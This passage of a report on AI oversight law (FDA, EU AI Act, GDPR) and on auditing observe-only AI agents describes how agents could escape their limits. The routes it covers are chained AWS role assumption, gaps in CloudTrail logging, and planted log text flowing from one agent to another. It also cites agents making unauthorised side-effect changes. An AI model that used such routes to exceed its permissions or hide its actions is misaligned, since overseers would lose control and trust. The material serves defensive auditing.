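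The first two criteria concern the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

The fourth criterion comes closest to testing who decides. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses and how they developed and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has time to think and chooses from the list, but cannot see which facts from the patient's record the software considered or which mattered most. The FDA therefore treats the software as a device.

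Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the manufacturer explains it, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the explanation. A doctor with two minutes to act can't study how a model was validated. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Direct evidence for that is thin, but the FDA's main argument doesn't depend on it.

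The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent uses under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. According to the law firm Covington, moving the limit to the fourth criterion answers that objection but leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

The rule for software that gives a single recommendation changed more. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, though, and it formally defended its stricter position as recently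 as January 2025, according to the National Law Review, so manufacturers can't be sure the new policy will last. Covington also points out that the FDA didn't define "clinically appropriate".

The change probably reduces patients' protection only slightly, because a doctor in a hurry can take the first item on a list as easily as a single recommendation.

### Why 24 hours differs from ten years

The FDA illustrates its policy with pairs of similar products, which it treats differently.

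| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA will regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
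| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury or in another emergency |

The two cardiovascular scores may use the same inputs and be equally accurate. But a doctor who learns that a patient has a high ten-year risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, consult a guideline and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, the doctor may have to treat the patient before checking anything. The second score is therefore more likely to determine what the doctor does, even though the software only displays a number in both cases.

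The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the FDA has not made clear which prediction periods would require review. The transplant example suggests that 90 days is long enough to avoid review, but a manufacturer whose software predicts a patient's risk over the next week has little guidance. The FDA would regulate the cardiovascular software, however long its prediction period, if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

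### The AI Act's exemption

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate.

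| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Offering a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing a new assessment based on earlier ones |
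| Performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions an official will need | Recommending an outcome for the case |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

A system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and therefore none on its outcome. The European Commission says that a provider can't meet this standard just by requiring a person to approve the output. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work. A provider also can't avoid the standard by dividing a system into parts. If one agent extracts facts from benefit applications,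 another scores them and a third drafts the letters, the Commission would assess all three as a single system.

A listed system that profiles people can't use the exemption and is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions, which might qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Most systems that predict how a particular person will behave or fare will also lose the exemption.

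The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but must record its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can request that record, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. But Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice, and it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often they do. Awareness alone is weak protection, since bad advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

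### What applies in December 2026

Neither the exemption nor Article 14 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025, with new bans on AI-generated sexual material from December 2, 2026 |
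| AI literacy, in its amended form | July 27, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including Articles 6(3) and 14 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The literacy rule is the one that most directly affects a hospital today. AI providers and organisations that use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Existing laws on medical devices and personal data still apply.

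If a provider puts a model of warning software on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private hospital that buys software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. If the hospital wants the same protections, it can write them into the contract.

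### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them. A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else.

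The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

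The Court rejected that argument, as the National Law Review explains. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person could not use these rights against SCHUFA, and the lender would often be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

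The judgment relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that Article 22 can apply even when bank staff are involved, provided they nearly always follow the score. But the Court did not give a percentage or examine how carefully any bank's staff reviewed applications.

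A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts. The score changed seven decisions out of a possible ten, so the follow rate is 70 percent. If the bank would have refused only 20 of them without the score, the same 97 refusals mean that the score changed 77 decisions out of a possible 80, so the follow rate is 96 percent.

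In February 2025 the Court strengthened people's right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much to disclose.

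In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 and generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so it would probably still count as solely automated if an employee approved every score without reading it. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

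The EU may also amend the GDPR through a separate proposal. On July 1, 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposal was still going through the legislative process and that disagreement had delayed a vote.

### One score under three laws

Suppose staff follow 97 of every 100 alerts from the hospital's warning software, which predicts whether a patient will seriously decline within 12 hours.

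| Law | Likely result | Would it change if staff followed only half the alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | The software is a device | No |
| AI Act | The software will be high-risk from August 2028, unless its model is already on the market | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The score may count as an automated decision | Possibly |

The US result is the clearest. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. It counts as a device regardless of how often staff follow its warnings, because it fails the first criterion for exclusion (the readings form a pattern) and the fourth (the warning is urgent).

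Under the AI Act, the software will be high-risk if EU medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they generally do for software that guides treatment. The Article 6(3) exemption covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it would not apply to software that is high-risk for this reason. The score would not qualify anyway, because it evaluates an individual's health.

The GDPR result is uncertain. The SCHUFA case concerned contracts and a score that one company passed to another, so a court might not apply it to a hospital that scores its own patients. Much would depend on what staff do after an alert. If a doctor examines the patient and orders further tests before prescribing anything, the doctor makes the decision, even though the score prompted it. If antibiotics follow almost every alert without an examination, the score is in effect the decision. The hospital would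 then probably need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that permits the practice, because the GDPR sets stricter conditions for automated decisions that use health data. It should therefore record what staff do between the alert and the treatment, as well as whether they follow the alert.

### Intended use and measured behaviour

The US and AI Act tests depend mainly on what a manufacturer intends its software to do, which may not reflect how much the software influences decisions. For example, two systems might help officials assess benefit claims. One finds legal provisions, and officials apply the first provision it lists in 95 percent of cases without reading the others. The other recommends an outcome, which officials reject half the time. The first system could be exempt as a preparatory tool while the second would be high-risk, even though the first may have more influence.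 The FDA's fourth criterion has a similar weakness, because giving doctors the means to check a recommendation doesn't ensure that they check it.

The main argument for judging intended use is that regulators can do it before anyone gets hurt. The Commission requires providers to classify a system before releasing it, when there is no behaviour to measure. Later measurements would also vary between hospitals, change as staff gained experience, and often be imprecise. If staff followed 48 of 50 alerts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 87 to 99 percent, so a regulator could not tell whether staff followed "almost all" alerts or just most of them.

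The manufacturer's stated purpose also doesn't settle a system's intended use. The European Commission says a provider can't avoid high-risk status by excluding certain uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote them. The July amendment goes further by treating an AI component of a product as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the provider built it only to improve efficiency.

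A test based on behaviour has its own problems. A vendor's legal duties could depend on how its customers work, which the vendor may be unable to see. And if the law penalised hospitals whose staff nearly always followed an alert, a hospital could comply by telling staff to ignore some correct alerts. To avoid this, a regulator would need to know how often staff follow wrong advice, which is harder to measure.

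Intended use is therefore the better test before release, but it is a poor reason to leave a system exempt indefinitely. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but not systems exempt under Article 6(3). Providers of exempt systems have assumed that their systems barely influence decisions, and nobody has to collect the data that would show if that assumption was wrong. Regulators could fix this by requiring these providers to measure, after six months of use, how often people who see the output change their decisions because of it.

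## Auditing that the limits hold

A company that says its AI system only observes should be able to show it, even if no regulator asks. Many companies probably can't. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The survey came from Illumio, a security company (Lagonsin, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 2026).

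Palo Alto Networks, another security company, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* that 40 percent of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, as had 46 percent of those in finance. Riley (2026) notes in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* that almost all respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI, but only 36 percent could monitor its behaviour in live use. A third sponsor, Cequence, reports that 94 percent of the leaders it surveyed were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent limited agents to what their tasks required.

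All three companies sell security products, so they benefit from alarming results. But respondents were describing their own organisations, and people tend to overrate their own oversight.

An audit can follow four steps. The auditor should be someone who didn't build the system, and should agree with the company beforehand on what counts as failure.

| Step | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trace permissions | A map of everything the system can reach, directly or through others | A route to a change that the inventory doesn't list |
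| Attempt forbidden changes | The state of a test copy before and after | Any difference outside the output channel |
| Check the logs | Records of the live system's calls | A change nobody can trace, a missing entry, or a log the system can alter |
| Measure influence | Overrides, review times and responses to planted errors | People follow more wrong advice than the agreed limit |

### Tracing what the system can reach

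The effect inventory starts from the agent's tools, while the auditor starts from the agent's identities, which can reveal routes that the inventory missed. AWS distinguishes the agent's own identity, the service account it runs under, the temporary credential for a single call, and the user it acts for. The auditor lists each identity's permissions from the live settings rather than from a design document.

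Some permissions let an identity obtain more permissions. On AWS, an account can "assume" a role and receive temporary credentials with that role's permissions. Suppose the log agent's account may read logs and assume a role called *report-publisher*, which may in turn assume *site-admin*. By assuming both roles, the agent can do anything a site administrator can. The auditor checks which roles each new role can assume until no new ones turn up, and also includes the permissions of any job the agent can trigger, for example by saving a file.

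An agent can also cause a change without obtaining anyone's permissions, if another agent acts on what it writes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates a graph of who delegated authority to whom from a graph of where information can flow. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a method for finding risky combinations. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write something that V can read, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions because even a reply can carry planted text. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do, plus everything that may be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through other agents.

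Suppose the company has these three agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Log agent | Server logs | Its report |
| Ticket agent | Reports from several teams | The list of repair tickets |
| Repair agent | Repair tickets | Servers, by restarting them |

The graph has two arrows:

log agent → ticket agent → repair agent

The log agent's effective autonomy includes restarting servers, but a reviewer who checked the three agents' permissions one at a time would probably approve them all. *AgentLens* (2026) treats an audit as a search for paths from outside input to security-critical operations. Here the path begins with anyone who can write a log line, so a visitor who gets a false error into the log might cause a restart.

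Parisel's example includes a less obvious combination, in which one agent requests a release and writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding. Neither agent has too much authority by the paper's measure, but the first can sway the decision on its own request. Parisel calls this collusion, though the test doesn't require either agent to intend it.

The full method draws an arrow only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the company's structure. This limits the graph to high-impact links, but an auditor checking an observe-only system should set the threshold to zero, because a single short link to an agent with write access is enough to disprove the claim that the system only observes. The distance also doesn't depend on whether an agent can read a file or delete it, a limitation Parisel acknowledges.

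An arrow shows only that influence is possible. Parisel's model leaves out timing and conditional approvals, so the arrow would be the same even if a person had to approve each ticket. To see whether the route works in practice, the auditor can put an invented error code into a log line in a test copy and check whether the code reaches the repair agent. Even if it doesn't, the route may still exist, because different wording might get through.

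### Attempting forbidden changes

Forensic investigators have long had to show that a tool reads without changing anything. To copy a suspect's hard drive without altering the evidence, they connect it through a write blocker, which lets the computer read the drive but not change it. NIST, the US standards agency, tests these devices against a published specification.

*A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006) explains how NIST came to require that a write blocker never transmit a modifying operation to a drive, whatever the computer sends. The first proposal was to block all write commands, but some commands that change a drive, such as SECURITY ERASE UNIT, don't have "write" in their names. The second was to block all "modifying" commands, including any that could cause a change and any that the drive's standard doesn't define. But some blockers replace the computer's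 command with a different one, so a rule about which incoming commands to block doesn't fully describe what they do. The final requirement therefore applies to what the blocker sends to the drive.

A company can define its own claim in the same way: no request the agent sends may change anything outside the output channel, whatever anyone asks it to do. As in the inventory, a request with unknown effects counts as a change.

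NIST also requires a blocker to return the data the computer asks for, pass on information about the drive accurately, and report the drive's errors. Without these requirements, a device that blocked all access to the drive would pass the test. The auditor should likewise confirm that the AI system can still do its job under its limits. Buyers can look up results for individual products. For example, the Office of Justice Programs summarises a 2006 report on a WiebeTech device that met all four requirements.

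The usual way to check a write blocker was to try writing to the drive, try formatting it, and see whether anything had changed. This test can miss a serious fault because drives accept many different write commands and an operating system normally uses only a few of them, as Livelsberger (2012) points out in *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*. Livelsberger wrote software that sent many of these commands, each to a different place on the drive, to show which ones got through. One of three blockers from leading manufacturers let a command called WRITE 16 through its USB connection. Ordinary attempts would never have revealed this fault, because every operating system he had tested used WRITE 10 instead. The manufacturer has since fixed it.

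Agents may have several routes to the same change too. *Metis* (2026) lists a built-in file tool, a shell command, a plugin, an alias and an outside service. If the company forbids 12 changes and the agent has five possible routes to each, the auditor has 60 attempts to make. The test works as follows:

1. Copy the system, with the same permissions and software versions, to a network that can't reach anything live.
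2. Record the state of everything in the copy.
3. Run a script that attempts each forbidden change by each route, using the AI system's own credentials.
4. Record the state again and compare.
5. Repeat each failed attempt with an administrator's credentials.

A script makes the attempts because the model might decline to try, which would reveal nothing about its permissions. The last step checks that each attempt would have worked if the permissions had allowed it. For example, a deletion may fail only because the copy lacks the table. NIST's paper describes the equivalent problem with hardware, where an older drive may ignore a new write command, so its contents stay the same even though the blocker let the command through. NIST therefore records the commands that reach the drive when the equipment is available. The auditor should also record the requests that reach the copy's databases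 and servers, which would reveal a change that was undone before the second comparison.

The comparison has to cover the whole copy. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) points out that a check on one location finds nothing if the agent takes a different route. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with the expected one in each of 507 business cases, which also reveals duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones.

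The auditor should make the same comparison after the agent has done ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found that agents caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 percent, so a correct result is weak evidence that an agent changed nothing else. Those agents had permission to change things, and an agent without it should cause far fewer side effects.

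A realistic copy also changes by itself, as programs write logs and clocks advance. To allow for this, the auditor can make two identical copies, replay the same recorded traffic in both, and run the AI system in only one. This applies the definition of noninterference, since any difference between the copies should come from the AI system. Some files may differ anyway, so the auditor first runs both copies without the AI system to identify them. If 14 files differ in that run and 15 differ when the log agent is present, the extra file needs an explanation. The agent could also have changed one of the 14, so the auditor should remove as many of those differences as possible, for example by setting both clocks to the same time.

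### Checking the logs

Logs show what the live system has done, but only if the system can't alter them. The safest place for them is a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. A company may have to set this up itself. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the Bedrock service doesn't log calls to models by default. Even when turned on, this logging misses calls made through some routes and can store records only in the same account, so the company has to copy them elsewhere.

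The auditor should first check that the logging is complete by searching the test copy's logs for the 60 forbidden attempts. If only 57 appear, the live logs probably have the same gap.

The next step is to search the live logs for changes. CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services, gives each request a *readOnly* field. For an agent that only observes, a search for requests where this field is false should return only writes to the output channel and any refused attempts. In one attack that AWS describes, an intruder tried to create a new user, and the log entry has *readOnly* set to false and an "AccessDenied" error. A refusal means the limit held, but somebody should find out why the agent made the attempt.

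An action labelled read-only can still be a step towards a change. AWS counts an action as read-only if it doesn't alter a resource, so CloudTrail gives that label to a request to assume a role, even though the request gives the caller another set of permissions. Suppose the log agent assumes an administrator's role and deletes a database. CloudTrail labels the deletion as a change but may record it only under the role's identity, where a search for changes under the agent's own identity would miss it. The auditor should also search for requests to assume roles and for changes under every role the agent can reach. AWS lets a company require callers to state a source identity, which stays attached when they move from one role to another.

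CloudTrail also doesn't record "data events", such as reading or writing a stored file, by default. These include calls to other agents through Bedrock, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. An agent could therefore overwrite files or pass work to another agent without appearing in the search. A DELETE command that the agent sends straight to a database isn't a request to AWS, so the auditor needs the database's own log as well.

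Finally, the auditor picks 20 recent changes to the live systems at random and tries to trace each one to the person or program that made it. This is often difficult. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 53 percent said they logged agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token, so an investigator first has to work out which actions were the developer's. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that companies be able to inspect the whole history of a task, including every delegation and data access, as a single record.

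### The limits of random testing

Even if the auditor traces all 20 changes, as many as 14 percent of all changes could still be untraceable, at 95 percent confidence. The same calculation applies to forbidden writes. Suppose the auditor makes 3,000 attempts, chosen at random, and the system refuses them all. If a share p of such attempts would succeed, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

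p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

When a test finds no forbidden writes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good estimate of the highest rate the test can't rule out. If 3,000 attempts produce no forbidden writes, and the live agent makes 50,000 similar calls a day, there could still be as many as 50 forbidden writes a day, though the true number may well be zero. To rule out more than one a day, the auditor would need about 150,000 attempts without a forbidden write. To rule out more than one a year, the auditor would need about 55 million.

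These figures are little help in judging the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose calls at random. Suppose the agent can make 20,000 different calls and only one gets past the limits. The chance that 3,000 random attempts all miss it is (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. An attacker who has found that call needs only one attempt. Random attempts may also be less varied than they look. If the same rule refuses 3,000 versions of one DELETE command, the auditor has mostly tested that one rule.

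The auditor therefore needs structural evidence, meaning facts about the system's design that rule out a whole class of calls. If the agent's database role has no right to run *archive_orders*, the agent can't run it directly, however it words the query. If the network has no route to the main database, the agent can't send it any command. This evidence also depends on assumptions, for example that the list of permissions is complete and that the database enforces it correctly. The 60 targeted attempts test those assumptions. For each forbidden change, the auditor should ask for a structural reason why it can't happen and at least one failed attempt by each route.

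Random testing is more useful for problems that permissions can't prevent. A sample of the log agent's reports, for example, can show how often they name the wrong server.

### Tracking influence

A system can pass all these tests and still cause harm through its advice. In Illumio's survey, 35 percent of respondents had received advice from AI that would have made them less secure if followed. Organisations don't always know who would catch such advice. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, 36 percent said people approve most AI actions before they happen, and 20 percent didn't know how people oversee AI decisions in their organisation.

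Properly measuring how far people follow the output takes a lot of work, so the auditor can track simpler indicators between measurements. Suppose engineers review 500 of the log agent's proposed repairs each quarter, and the company also plants 30 wrong proposals, which the executor would refuse to run.

| Indicator | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the engineers accepted | 460 (92%) | 495 (99%) |
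| Proposals they overrode | 40 (8%) | 5 (1%) |
| Proposals that an independent check found wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Median review time | 90 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Planted errors they accepted | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

The independent check found as many wrong proposals as before, which suggests that agreement didn't rise because the agent had improved. In the third quarter the engineers overrode only five proposals, so they must have accepted at least 35 of the 40 wrong ones. Review times also suggest that engineers were approving proposals without reading the evidence. If the evidence for a proposal takes a minute to read, an engineer who decides in six seconds hasn't read it. A short review isn't always careless, though, because some proposals are obviously right.

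The planted errors give the most direct evidence. The engineers accepted 20 percent of them in the first quarter (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 37 percent) and 60 percent in the third (42 to 75 percent). If the company had set a limit of 25 percent, the third quarter would clearly have failed, and the first would have passed with some doubt. The planted proposals have to resemble real ones, or the engineers will learn to recognise them. A hospital can plant its errors in the records of patients who have already gone home.

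### When to audit again

An audit describes the system on the day of the test. The standard for a common type of hard drive went through seven versions between 1994 and 2004. NIST's paper lists 21 write commands, and only four of them appeared in all seven versions. A write blocker that passed a test in 1998 might not have stopped commands added later.

Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. A company doesn't always have to repeat the whole audit, because different changes affect different evidence.

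| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Comparisons after ordinary work, and influence |
| New tool, tool version or credential | Permission tracing, forbidden attempts and log checks |
| Another agent or program starts reading the output | Permission tracing, and a test of the new route |
| New approval step, display or group of reviewers | Permission tracing if the approval step changed, and influence |
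| New log settings or storage | Log checks |
| No known change | Permission tracing every three months |

If the company enforces the limits outside the model, replacing the model doesn't affect the structural evidence. But the new model may use its permitted tools differently or write more persuasive reports, so earlier results about the old model's behaviour and influence no longer apply.

The last row covers changes that nobody reported. AWS recommends a quarterly review to find permissions that have gradually widened or that the agent no longer uses. If another team writes a script that acts on the agent's reports, the script could run for up to three months before the next review. The company can store a hash of the agent's settings with the audit, but that would reveal only changes to the agent itself. To find the script sooner, the company could rebuild the permission graph every night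 from the live settings of all its systems, and suspend the agent's access to the output channel if the graph shows a new path by which the agent could cause a change.
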